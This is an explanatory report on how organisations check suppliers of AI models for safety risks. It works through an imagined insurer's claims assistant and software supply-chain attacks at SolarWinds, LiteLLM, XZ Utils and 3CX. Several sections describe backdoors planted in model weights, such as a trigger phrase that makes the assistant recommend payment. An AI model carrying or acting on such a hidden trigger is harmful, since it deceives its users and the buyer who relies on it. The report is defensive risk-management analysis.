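# Checking supplied AI models for safety risks through vendor assurance

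## What a buyer inherits from a supplied model and how suppliers are checked

Vendor assurance is how an organisation gains confidence in its suppliers, through questionnaires, certificates, audits, contract terms and regular reviews. Banks, hospitals and public bodies use it for suppliers of everything from payroll to cloud storage. They now apply it to artificial intelligence as well, because most of them buy a large AI model, or a product that contains one, rather than train their own.

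A supplied AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with the code that runs them. A training process, not a programmer, sets the numbers, adjusting them over a huge body of text or images until the model gives useful output. A foundation model is one trained broadly enough to serve many purposes, and the organisation that trained it is the upstream developer. The supplier is the organisation that sells the buyer the model or a product containing it. Often the supplier and the upstream developer are different companies. The upstream developer is then a fourth party, meaning a supplier's own supplier, with whom the buyer has no contract. The buyer is at the end of this chain and inherits whatever the other companies put into the model or product. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that each company in an AI supply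 chain generally sees and controls only the parts it manages.

### Four routes to the buyer

The simplest way to use a supplied model is through direct access over the internet. The model runs on the upstream developer's machines, and the buyer's software sends it text and gets text back. The buyer can read what the developer publishes, chiefly the system card (a report on the model's abilities, tests and known risks), and can try as many inputs as its budget and the terms of service allow, but it cannot inspect the weights. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) points out that an outsider may have no way to tell whether a system is a single learned model or a combination of learned parts and hand-written rules.

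Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and a buyer can run such an open-weight model on its own machines. This gives the buyer more access than any other route. It can scan the files, keep one version fixed, run any number of tests and study the weights with research tools. It can also compare the file's checksum, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with the one the developer published. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from cyber security agencies in eight countries, explains that a matching checksum shows that the file is the one the source published, but not whether anyone altered it before then.

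A buyer may instead get a fine-tuned derivative, which is a foundation model that the supplier has trained further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Makers of legal assistants, for example, fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal documents. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the upstream developer provides both the base model and the computing infrastructure for fine-tuning, so the supplier may never hold the weights either. The buyer can test the finished product but depends largely on the supplier for information about the underlying model.

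Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. Within hours, a developer routed the tool's traffic through a proxy server and read the model's identifier, which pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake. About a quarter of the computing used to make the final model went into the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Customers learned about the base by luck, since VentureBeat reported that Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception and that the company soon blocked it in Composer 2 too. Cursor had also obtained Kimi through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, so its product depended on two fourth parties, Moonshot and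 Fireworks.

Finally, a model can arrive as a feature inside other software, where the buyer sees the least of it. Sheh and Geappen imagine an update that adds an AI predictive keyboard to a tablet running medical records software. A clinician who has used the old keyboard for years may not notice that a model now influences what goes into patients' files. A buyer has to know such a feature is there before testing it, and can then test it only through the product's own screens.

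The running example is an imaginary insurer that pays $400,000 a year for an assistant that reads insurance claims, summarises the documents and suggests what to do next. The assistant handles 200,000 requests a month, or 2.4 million a year, at about 17 cents each. The software supplier built it by fine-tuning an open-weight model from another company. The insurer can download and test that base model if it learns the model's name, but the supplier keeps the fine-tuned weights that the insurer's claims staff depend on.

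### Three hazards

Harmful behaviour is unsafe or unwanted conduct that nobody planned. It comes from the training data, the training method or the supplier's configuration of the model. Sheh and Geappen give the example of a system that summarises a doctor's appointment and includes a made-up test result. The insurer's equivalent would be a summary that includes an injury the claim never mentioned. If that happened once in 10,000 requests, it would happen about 20 times a month.

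A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately planted in a model's weights and that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Suppose someone with access to the base model's training taught it to recommend payment whenever a claim contains a certain odd phrase. The insurer could process all 2.4 million requests in a year without encountering the phrase, and the assistant would seem to work properly. NCSC New Zealand's definition of the attack includes normal performance when the trigger is absent, so good results on ordinary tests are weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Fine-tuning the model may not remove a backdoor either.

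Malicious code in the model file or the software around it attacks the computer, even when the model's answers are sensible. Many developers save models with pickle, a Python tool whose files can contain instructions that a computer may run when it loads them. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts more than two million. A security database had flagged these models for code that runs on loading, hidden changes to a model's structure or unsafe operations during use. Open-source projects referred to 3,757 of the flagged models, across more than 5,000 code repositories, and developers had fine-tuned 419 further models from flagged ones. One flagged model, which judges the mood of a text, had more than 655,000 downloads. A flag does not prove that a model has harmed anyone, and a file poses little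 danger if nobody loads it. Still, in the usage patterns they extracted, Nguyen and colleagues found no sign that developers checked where a model came from or cleaned it before use.

Of these hazards, only malicious code resembles ordinary software risk. Checkers know roughly what to look for, and a scanner can search the code for suspicious instructions. Scanners do miss things, and malicious model files have passed the checks on popular sharing platforms. Flaws found in common software packages usually get a number in the CVE system, a public register of known flaws that any buyer can compare with its own inventory. NCSC New Zealand also recommends a good remedy, file formats that hold weights and no executable code, and sees few significant downsides to them.

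Harmful behaviour and backdoors are in the weights, so a safer file format does not remove them. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). No single parameter corresponds to the invented injury or the odd phrase, so a scanner has no line to match. There is also no established register of model risks to consult. For *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025), researchers had to search Hugging Face discussions and GitHub issue pages. They gathered 3,919 possible reports of risks in models, kept 325 after cleaning, and called for a database like CVE. Even a good register would help less with harmful behaviour than with software flaws, because whether a behaviour is harmful depends on the job. A model that tends to agree with whoever is writing may be tolerable in a tool for drafting advertisements,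 but it costs money in a claims assistant.

### The supplier-management cycle

US bank regulators set out a detailed version of the usual cycle in 2023, in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*. It starts from the principle that a bank which hands work to a supplier stays as responsible for that work as if its own staff did it. The National Law Review lists the stages as planning, due diligence and selection, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination. In plainer words the buyer ranks, questions, contracts, monitors and exits, and each step has tools with a purpose of their own:

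- Ranking identifies the suppliers whose failure would do the most damage, so that the buyer examines its payments processor more closely than its caterer.
- Questioning uses several tools. A questionnaire looks for missing safeguards, such as weak control over who can log in. Certificates and auditors' reports look for safeguards that exist only on paper. A bill of materials, which is a list of components, looks for parts with known flaws, and financial statements look for a supplier about to go under.
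- A contract finds little by itself. It settles who must do what and who pays for a failure, and it can give the buyer a right to audit the supplier and to hear about incidents.
- Monitoring looks for decline after the purchase: worse service, a lapsed certificate, a new breach.
- Exit planning looks for dependence, meaning a supplier that the buyer could not replace in time.

Most of these tools assess a company and its procedures. A bill of materials covers the product, but it lists the parts without describing how a model among them behaves. Ranking suppliers has a further weakness with AI, because a supplier's rank usually reflects the job the buyer hired it for. The maker of an office tool may rank near the bottom, and if an update adds a model to the tool, the maker's rank stays the same unless somebody notices.

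In September 2026, banking regulators proposed replacing the 2023 guidance, a change that could widen that gap a little. The draft would drop the separate category of critical activities and have banks judge each relationship by the size and likelihood of the harm it could cause, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). It would also accept that a bank may not keep extensive inventories of low-risk suppliers, such as those providing office support, whose products could gain an AI feature without anyone reviewing it. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that comments are open until 16 December 2026. The 2023 guidance stands until the regulators finish, though neither version is binding.

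Under the 2023 guidance, a bank whose supplier will not share the information it asks for should record the gap, look for other information, add its own controls or consider another supplier. This situation is close to normal with foundation models, since most upstream developers, according to Sheh and Geappen, offer a black box and ask for trust. Participants at the industry meeting recorded in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) found it hard to choose outside models they could trust, and their teams often relied on company agreements and internal checks. In an opinion piece that fits the summit's account, *The hidden fragility of AI supply chains*, Gözüküçük-Ugurlu argues that updated contract language reassures purchasing and legal teams while deeper dependencies go unexamined. Such agreements and checks had already missed attacks through ordinary software, such as the one discovered in 2020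 at SolarWinds, a maker of network-management programs.

### When an answer reveals a hazard

Much of the cycle consists of asking somebody else for an answer. A certificate or a contractual promise is an answer too, in a more formal shape. For a supplier's answer to reveal a hazard, four conditions must all hold:

1. Knowledge: someone at the supplier knows of the hazard.
2. Coverage: the buyer's question covers it.
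3. Truth: the answer is truthful.
4. Currency: the answer still holds for the version in use.

Knowledge is the hardest condition to meet for anything in the weights. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a user may be unaware of risks built in further up the chain. An upstream company may keep what it knows to itself, probably for commercial reasons. It may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when several companies' components work together, and so first appear when the user runs the system. In any of these cases, the insurer's supplier would have nothing to report. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) recommend that responsibility for each risk fall to whoever in the chain has the best information about it, and that upstream developers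 report the risks they identify to the companies building on their models. This would help with risks the developer knows about, but not with a backdoor that the developer has missed too.

A supplier's answer can easily fail to cover the whole risk a buyer asks about, even when both are careful. NCSC New Zealand suggests that buyers ask how a supplier ensures nobody has maliciously modified its model. The insurer's supplier could correctly reply that it verifies the checksum of every file it downloads. That check covers tampering between the upstream developer and the supplier, but not anything that happened to the model earlier.

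A supplier can mislead buyers by leaving information out. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2 did not deny that the model was built on Kimi, but even a customer who read it closely would have been misled. VentureBeat argues that companies currently benefit from obscuring which base model they use, especially if it is Chinese. Contractual penalties for false statements can counter this incentive, but they cannot make a supplier disclose what it does not know.

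Information about a supplied model needs to be current because models change more often than annual reviews take place. If the insurer's supplier moves to a new base model in June, the questionnaire from January no longer describes the product in use. The model can also change from one request to the next. In an example from Sheh and Geappen, a hospital's chatbot normally uses a specialised medical model but silently switches to a general one whenever the medical model is unavailable.

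A buyer that runs its own tests on a model no longer depends on the supplier's knowledge or honesty. It still has to test the version its staff use and try inputs that would expose a problem.

All four conditions must hold, so their probabilities multiply, and the result cannot exceed the lowest of them. Suppose the base model under the claims assistant contains a backdoor. The insurer might guess at a 10% chance that the supplier knows, a 50% chance that the question covers it, a 90% chance of a truthful answer and an 80% chance that the answer is still current, with each figure assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The questionnaire would then have a 3.6% chance of revealing the backdoor. A perfectly worded question would double that to 7.2%, but no improvement to the question, the contract or the review schedule could raise it above 10%. Suppliers can scan a model file for malicious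 code, so the chance that the supplier knows about such code might be 80%. With the other figures unchanged, the questionnaire would have about a 29% chance of revealing the code, or 58% with the perfectly worded question.

These figures are invented, but they show that a supplier's report of no backdoor can be weak evidence. If the insurer initially put the probability of a backdoor at 1%, such a report should lower it only to about 0.96%.

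## Why vendor checks missed major software supply chain attacks

In a software supply chain attack, someone corrupts a program at its maker, and the maker's customers install the malicious version. None of the attacks described here involved a tampered model, but they are the closest thing to a track record for vendor assurance against deliberately planted hazards. Two of them hit LiteLLM, a program that many AI developers use to reach their models.

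### SolarWinds and the signed update

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that monitors an organisation's network, and customers give it wide access so that it can do this. Hackers reached the company's build process in about September 2019, according to the *Report on the SolarWinds Cyber Espionage Attack and Institutions' Response* (New York State Department of Financial Services, 2021). This process turns programmers' source code into software that customers can install. The hackers first inserted test changes, which went out in an October update. On 20 February 2020 they inserted malware, later named Sunburst. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate, found that the attackers' tool swapped one source file while the build was running and then put the original back, so a programmer who read the stored code would have found nothing wrong.

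SolarWinds then signed the infected updates, like its others. A digital signature lets a customer confirm that a file came from whoever holds the supplier's signing key and hasn't been changed since. Both were true of the Sunburst updates, so they passed the check. About 18,000 customers installed them between March and June 2020. Sunburst stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, long enough to outlast a short trial on a test machine. The hackers removed it from new updates in June, but it remained on systems that already had it. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the wider campaign, which compromised at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

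FireEye, a security company that used Orion, found Sunburst while investigating a break-in on its own network. It told SolarWinds on 12 December 2020, and SolarWinds told the public the next day.

Of the four conditions for a revealing answer (knowledge, coverage, truth and currency), knowledge is the one that plainly failed. If a customer had asked in July 2020 whether Orion contained malware, SolarWinds would have said no and believed it. A perfect bill of materials would still have listed the correct components, because the malware was inside one of SolarWinds's own. A contract requiring instant notice of any confirmed breach would have warned the customer at most a day earlier, after about nine months of exposure.

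### What the New York regulator found

After the announcement, the New York department, which supervises banks and insurers, interviewed 88 companies that had been running a vulnerable version of Orion. Thirty-six had Sunburst, and the other 52 were exposed only to Supernova, a separate weakness in Orion that SolarWinds announced on 24 December.

Some of the companies had not ranked SolarWinds as a critical supplier, even though Orion had privileged access to their networks. The department reasonably took this as a sign of weak supplier management, but it is less clear what a higher ranking would have changed. If it only meant a longer questionnaire, SolarWinds still could not have disclosed malware it did not know about. A higher ranking would have helped if it had led a company to restrict what Orion could reach. The department recommends such restrictions and advises companies to assume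 that any software they install, and any supplier, could become a route for an attack.

The companies did much better once they knew what to look for. Within three days of the announcement, 34 of the 36 with Sunburst had removed it by disconnecting Orion or installing a clean version. Of the other two, one had Orion only on an isolated test system and the other had first installed the wrong patch. Ten of the 36 stopped using Orion altogether. Of the 52 companies with only Supernova, 47 had dealt with it by 20 December, four days before SolarWinds announced it, because they had already patched or disconnected Orion in response to the news about Sunburst.

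These results show that knowing where a product runs helps staff act quickly when a warning comes. They are less reassuring about safety overall, because Sunburst had been on those systems for at least six months by then. No company the department regulates reported that the hackers had actively exploited its network, but the hackers would have had plenty of time to do so.

The department's findings on patching pose a problem for people who write security questionnaires. Before Sunburst was discovered, SolarWinds released updates in August and October 2020 that would have removed it, but the 36 infected companies had installed neither. However, 16 of the 52 companies with only Supernova had not patched Orion since 2019 or earlier, two of them not since 2017, and the department accepts that this neglect may have spared them Sunburst. A company that installed every update would have had Sunburst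 from spring until late summer, while one that installed none would never have had it. Companies that updated in spring and then stopped were worst off because the malware stayed on their systems.

Asking in a questionnaire whether a company patches promptly therefore doesn't reliably show how exposed it is to this kind of attack. Patching is still the better policy, because the companies that had stopped patching still had other flaws that attackers could look up.

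### The Security Statement in court

In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors. Much of the case concerned the "Security Statement", a page on SolarWinds's website that described strong passwords, limited access to systems and secure development methods. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds used this page as its official response to customers' security questionnaires while its internal reviews contradicted it. One internal presentation described access to critical systems as inappropriate.

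In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claim about the Security Statement continue. At that stage a court assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they would break the law. He therefore did not find that SolarWinds lied, and the company denied the charges. The SEC (2025) dropped the case on 20 November "with prejudice", meaning that it cannot bring the same claims again, so no finding will follow. It described this as an exercise of its discretion and did not say whether it still believed the allegations.

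If the allegations were right, SolarWinds gave untruthful answers about its security, in addition to not knowing about the attack. Honest answers would still not have revealed Sunburst, but they would have revealed that the company controlled access badly. The regulator alleged that the intruders first got in through SolarWinds' remote-access system with stolen credentials. A buyer who knew about the weakness could have chosen another product or isolated Orion from the rest of its network. Most security questionnaires are designed to find weaknesses that make an attack more likely, rather than the attack itself. This information is useful if the buyer is prepared to act on it.

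According to the SEC's complaint, a security firm that used Orion and had seen suspicious activity involving it asked SolarWinds in October 2020 whether it had seen anything similar. An employee said no, although another customer had reported similar activity months before. SolarWinds had not traced the cause of either report, so a truthful answer would not have identified Sunburst, but it might have led the two customers to share what they had found, perhaps weeks before FireEye's discovery. The New York department also found that several organisations had apparently noticed part of the campaign before December, and that some never said so publicly.

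### LiteLLM and the poisoned scanner

LiteLLM is an open-source program that gives developers one interface to more than 100 AI models. Because it passes requests to those models, it often holds the keys to a company's AI accounts. If the maker of the insurer's claims assistant used it, the company behind LiteLLM would be a fourth party to the insurer, and the insurer might never have heard of it. Programmers usually fetch LiteLLM from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of shared code. TechInformed reported nearly 3.5 million LiteLLM downloads in one day at the end of March 2026.

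That month's attack began at Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, a scanner that searches software for known flaws. On 19 March, someone used compromised credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy. LiteLLM scanned its code with Trivy as part of its build and had not specified a version, so it ran a malicious one. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, explain that this was so damaging because every step of the build shared one environment. The credentials for publishing new releases were stored there, so the scanner could read them.

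On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, followed soon afterwards by a second. They did not change LiteLLM's source code, so a buyer who inspected it would have found nothing wrong. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The packages collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's. Some of the people at risk had never chosen LiteLLM; another program they used had fetched it automatically. Customers of LiteLLM's own cloud service were not affected, nor were users of its official container image, a ready-made package with fixed versions of all components.

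As with SolarWinds, an outside company found the malware. FutureSearch was the first to report the package to PyPI, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). TechInformed reports that a programming mistake made the malware crash, which exposed it. If the attackers had been more careful, the 40 minutes could have been much longer.

Here too, the vendor lacked the knowledge to warn buyers, since LiteLLM did not know that its scanner was malicious. Even a perfect bill of materials for LiteLLM would probably not have helped, because such a list normally covers what is in the product, and the scanner was only used to build it. Most users also had no contract to enforce, because they had downloaded a free program. A good enough questionnaire could have helped. LiteLLM's engineers knew how their build was arranged, so a buyer who asked where the company kept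 its publishing credentials, and which other programs could read them, would have learned of a serious weakness. Buyers more typically ask whether a supplier scans its software for vulnerabilities, and LiteLLM could have answered yes even though the attackers got in through the scanner.

### Whether a sound certificate would have helped

LiteLLM's website at the time advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate, both of which involve an outside auditor looking at a company's security practices. Two days after the attack, TechCrunch reported that a start-up called Delve had handled LiteLLM's certification. An anonymous Substack post had already accused Delve of producing fake compliance reports, which Delve denied on 20 March. According to TechInformed, Delve says that it does not carry out audits, that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers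 may bring their own auditor. Delve later offered customers free repeat audits and security tests.

The accusations against Delve, even if true, do not establish that a better certificate would have prevented the attack on LiteLLM. The strongest argument for certificates is that an honest auditor could have objected to a build in which a scanner had access to publishing credentials, and TechInformed notes that the SOC 2 criteria let auditors report poor management of suppliers. But the malicious versions of Trivy appeared only five days before the attack, and no annual audit would have caught them in that time.

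LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, then announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would renew both credentials with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and find independent auditors to check its practices. LiteLLM also separated the steps of its build and began signing its container images. On 8 September, it told customers in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that an independent auditor had validated the new report, but it did not name the auditor or give the period examined.

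Six weeks later, on 21 October, attackers published another malicious version. This time, in LiteLLM's words, its release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), by the company's security director and one of its engineers, traces the attack to 27 May, when a file containing the master key to an internal tool went into a public code repository. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key, so it was still valid when LiteLLM announced its new audit report.

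On 10 October someone used the key to enter the internal tool, which runs AI agents that write code. They took a login token belonging to the owner of the company's account on GitHub, where it keeps its code. The token gave them the owner's full powers without a second login check. The attacker then stole similar tokens from two engineers. A LiteLLM release normally needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in the office, but earlier that week the company had relaxed the rule to ship fixes faster. Any two engineers could now release a version if one started it and the other approved it, so the attacker used one stolen token for each step. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to switch off the original rule anyway.

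The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI copies were frozen by 13:23. According to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. A prompt warning could have helped, since a customer who heard at 13:00 had about three hours to change its credentials before the first of these attempts, but a contract allowing the supplier 72 hours to give notice would not have. Paying did protect customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release, because that release was separate and not because of any promise in the contract.

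One company's experience is not enough to judge the value of certificates, and the new auditor may have done a good job. But its report had none of the problems alleged against Delve, and it still did not prevent a worse failure, in which the official release process itself produced the malware. Timing was part of the problem, because even if the auditor had examined the approval rule and found it excellent, that finding would have gone out of date that week.

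In this case the vendor, LiteLLM, knew in May that keys had leaked. A questionnaire in September could have asked for every credential exposed in the past year and the date the company cancelled each one. To answer, someone would have had to look up the date for the master key and might have found that there was none. Of the cases here, this is the one where a better question had the most realistic chance of preventing the attack.

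LiteLLM's standard answers for buyers, published in *Data Privacy and Security*, give its SOC 2 status, confirm that it has an incident-handling programme, and report that its latest vulnerability scans found nothing serious. These statements may all be true, but the page mentions neither compromise. The company's blog describes both frankly and in detail. A buyer would learn far more from an hour reading those posts than from the prepared questionnaire answers.

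### XZ Utils and 3CX

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools maintained by volunteers and found in most versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping with the project and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions containing a backdoor that could give an attacker control of affected machines. Some of the code the backdoor needed was only in the packaged releases, not in the public repository where other programmers would look. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than they should. By then, it had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

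Someone on the supplier's side of XZ Utils did know about the backdoor, but vendor checks also depend on truthful answers. Even a perfect questionnaire might have been filled in by Jia Tan, the maintainer who planted the backdoor, with satisfactory answers throughout. There was no company to sign a contract, and a volunteer using a false name has little to fear from a penalty clause. A bill of materials would have listed the software accurately without raising any alarm, though it would have helped buyers find affected machines after Freund discovered the backdoor.

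The attack on 3CX, a maker of business telephone software, went through two suppliers. In 2022 a 3CX employee installed X_TRADER, a discontinued financial trading program, on a personal computer. Attackers had already corrupted the copy on the maker's website. They used it to steal the employee's work credentials, reached 3CX's build systems and put malware into its desktop application, which 3CX signed and sent to customers in March 2023. Mandiant, the security company that investigated, linked the attackers to North Korea and said it had not previously seen one software supply chain attack lead to another.

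Buyers ask suppliers which other companies they depend on, but 3CX did not depend on X_TRADER, so even a complete list of 3CX's suppliers or a bill of materials for its product would have omitted it. A buyer could have asked whether staff could reach company systems from personal computers, and the answer might have exposed a weakness, but nobody at 3CX could have reported the malware itself. When customers' antivirus programs began to flag the application, 3CX at first treated the warnings as possible false alarms, so for several days customers who trusted their own tools were better informed than those who trusted 3CX.

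### The federal attestation form

The US government's response to SolarWinds relied heavily on signed statements from suppliers. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, ordered federal agencies to have software producers attest that they followed official guidance on secure development. A standard form followed in March 2024, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington. Among other things, the supplier confirmed that it kept the environments where it built software separate and protected, and that it made an effort to know where its components came from. A senior officer had to sign the form, and a deliberately false statement could be a crime.

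Parts of the attestation requirement addressed real weaknesses. In March 2026, LiteLLM used one shared environment and left its publishing credentials accessible to a scanner, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to keep build environments separate. An honest officer would have had to fix this before signing. The threat of prosecution might also have made SolarWinds more careful about its Security Statement. But the duty to attest applied only to the producer of the finished product that an agency used, not to the makers of its components, and it exempted open-source programs that agencies downloaded themselves. Both limits would have excluded LiteLLM in many cases. Attestation also doesn't protect against malware that the signing officer doesn't know about.

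On 23 January 2026, OMB issued memorandum M-26-05, which withdrew the requirement that every agency collect the same attestation. OMB's director, Russell Vought, called the old rules "unproven and burdensome" and argued that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security, distracted agencies from setting requirements suited to their own needs, and ignored insecure hardware. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* explains that agencies must still keep full inventories of their software and hardware and remain responsible for checking that suppliers are secure. They may still use the attestation form and may write contracts that require a bill of materials on request.

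Critics objected quickly. In Cyber Daily's *Trump administration rescinds ‘unproven and burdensome’ Biden-era secure software initiative* (2026), Patrick Münch, security chief of the software company Mondoo, called the decision a "step backward at precisely the wrong moment". Münch argued that the government had used its buying power to set a minimum standard for all its suppliers, and gave this up just as attackers were moving to malware that spreads by itself from one developer to the next. Münch also urged agencies to verify the software they run whether or not they collect attestations. Mondoo sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, so the advice suits its business, but the LiteLLM attacks two and nine months later fit the warning.

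Vought was right that the form was unproven. It was required for less than two years, and nobody appears to have compared breaches between suppliers that signed it and those that did not. The same lack of evidence is a reason to doubt that the form was useless. Münch has the stronger argument on common standards, because a large supplier can refuse a single agency's questions more easily than a government-wide rule. Neither argument addresses the most common failure in these cases, in which the supplier does not know that its software has been compromised.

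### Attacks that leave no record

Every case described here is an attack that succeeded, so the cases can't show how often vendor checks prevent attacks. If a buyer rejects a careless supplier because of its poor questionnaire answers, and hackers break into that supplier a year later, the buyer has no incident to report and may never hear about the break-in. Similarly, if an auditor persuades a company to move its publishing credentials somewhere safer and this prevents an attack, there is no incident to record.

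In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker first tried to get a malicious change to the release system approved in the normal way. The repository had strict limits on who could approve changes, and the attempt failed. The attacker then used the owner's token to override the rules. Jensen and Wang describe the failed attempt only because the attacker later succeeded, and without that success there would probably have been no public account of it.

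Some invented figures show how misleading this could be. Suppose the insurer uses 300 suppliers and rejects 15 others each year because of their questionnaire answers. Suppose also that 2% of the accepted suppliers suffer a serious breach in a given year, against 6% of the rejected ones. Choosing safer suppliers in place of those 15 then avoids 0.6 breaches a year, or one every 20 months. But the insurer sees only the breaches at suppliers that passed its checks, about six a year, and may well decide that the checks are worthless. It can't tell from those six whether the questionnaires justify their cost. It would need to find out what later happened to the suppliers it rejected, which buyers have little reason to do.

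Failures can go unrecorded too. FireEye began to uncover the SolarWinds attack after noticing an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. A crash exposed the malware in LiteLLM in March, a half-second delay exposed the backdoor in XZ Utils, and antivirus alerts exposed the 3CX attack. There may well be similar attacks that nobody has noticed, so the known cases cannot give a reliable failure rate.

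Whatever the true rate, the cases support the conclusion that a supplier cannot disclose what it does not know. That limit matters even more for a backdoor in a model's weights. All of the clues above came from software disturbing a computer in a way that a person or another program could notice, but a claims assistant with a backdoor need not crash, slow down or contact a strange web address.

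## Finding out which model is inside: inventories, bills of materials and signatures

A buyer cannot question, test or withdraw a model that it does not know it has, so its first job is to list every product that contains a model and trace each model to its upstream developer. The list helps when someone announces that a particular model has a backdoor, because the buyer must then find out within hours which of its products use that model and what those products can access. The list will not reveal the backdoor itself.

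### Listing the products and tracing their models

Purchase records are the natural place to start, but they miss old software that gained a model in an update and tools that employees chose for themselves. Sheh and Geappen mention staff who use AI systems to summarise work emails or meetings without their employer's approval or knowledge. The insurer would also need to check the release notes for software it already owns, employees' expense claims, the web services its network contacts and the access keys it has issued for AI services. Then it could ask all 300 suppliers whether anything they supply uses a machine-learning model, and ask again whenever a contract renews.

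For each product it finds, the buyer traces the model back to whoever trained it. Sheh and Geappen offer a simple method that divides the supply chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and gives each organisation a role. A model has creators, hosts (who store or run it) and users (who choose it for a product), and one company can have several roles. The method needs little technical knowledge because its purpose is to find out whom to ask. For the claims assistant, the insurer would list the upstream developer as creator of the base model, the supplier as its user and as creator of the fine-tuned version, and perhaps a cloud company as host of both.

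Sheh and Geappen define data broadly, as anything that influences the output. If the assistant looks up the insurer's policy wordings while it summarises a claim, those wordings belong on the list too, with the insurer as their creator. The buyer will eventually reach a company that refuses to name its source. The buyer should record the refusal and the date, because an empty cell could also mean that nobody has asked.

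### Ranking suppliers by what the model can do

A ranking designed to protect personal data puts the supplier with the most customer records first. That works for data breaches, but a model can do a lot of harm without holding much data. Some companies made the same kind of mistake with ordinary software. The New York regulator found that they had not ranked SolarWinds as critical, even though Orion had access to their networks.

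For a model, the buyer should look at what its output can cause before a person checks it, and at which systems it can reach. It also matters who can put text in front of the model, since an attacker with a backdoor needs some way to deliver the trigger. Anyone who files a claim can send words to the claims assistant. Applied to five invented products at the insurer, the two approaches give different orders:

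| Product | Data the supplier holds | What the model can do | Rank by data | Rank by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool for the customer archive | All customer records | Shows passages to staff, changes nothing | 1 | 4 |
| Claims assistant | Current claim files | Recommends payments after reading documents from strangers | 2 | 2 |
| Meeting recorder | Recordings of staff | Emails summaries that nobody checks first | 3 | 3 |
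| Coding assistant | Some source code | Writes and runs code on machines that store passwords | 4 | 1 |
| Marketing writer | Almost none | Drafts text for an editor | 5 | 5 |

The coding assistant moves from fourth place to first. Under the old ranking, its supplier might have received a short questionnaire and no testing. The archive search tool drops, but its supplier could still lose every customer's records. The insurer should therefore keep both rankings and use the higher of a supplier's two positions to decide how closely to examine it.

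The insurer will have to collect the information for the new ranking itself. For its May 2026 guidance on AI parts lists, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered a field for how much a system decides or does on its own. Its members agreed that this could help a buyer judge the damage from a compromised system, but they left it out, partly because different countries may deal with autonomy through safety rules.

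### The G7 list of minimum elements

The working group's guidance, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, comes from the cyber security agencies of the G7 countries, in collaboration with the European Commission. It extends the parts lists that software makers already produce. An AI bill of materials on this pattern has 50 fields in seven clusters:

- Metadata describes the list itself, including who wrote it, when, and with which tool. It also holds the author's digital signature.
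- System-level properties cover the whole product: its components, its producer, how data moves between the parts, and what happens to users' data.
- Models covers each model's identity, origin, training and licence.
- Dataset properties give the source, content, sensitivity and licence of each dataset.
- Infrastructure lists the software needed to run the system and links to a hardware list if there is one.
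- Security properties cover safeguards, certificates and where to look up known vulnerabilities.
- Key performance indicators include security test results and operating figures such as uptime.

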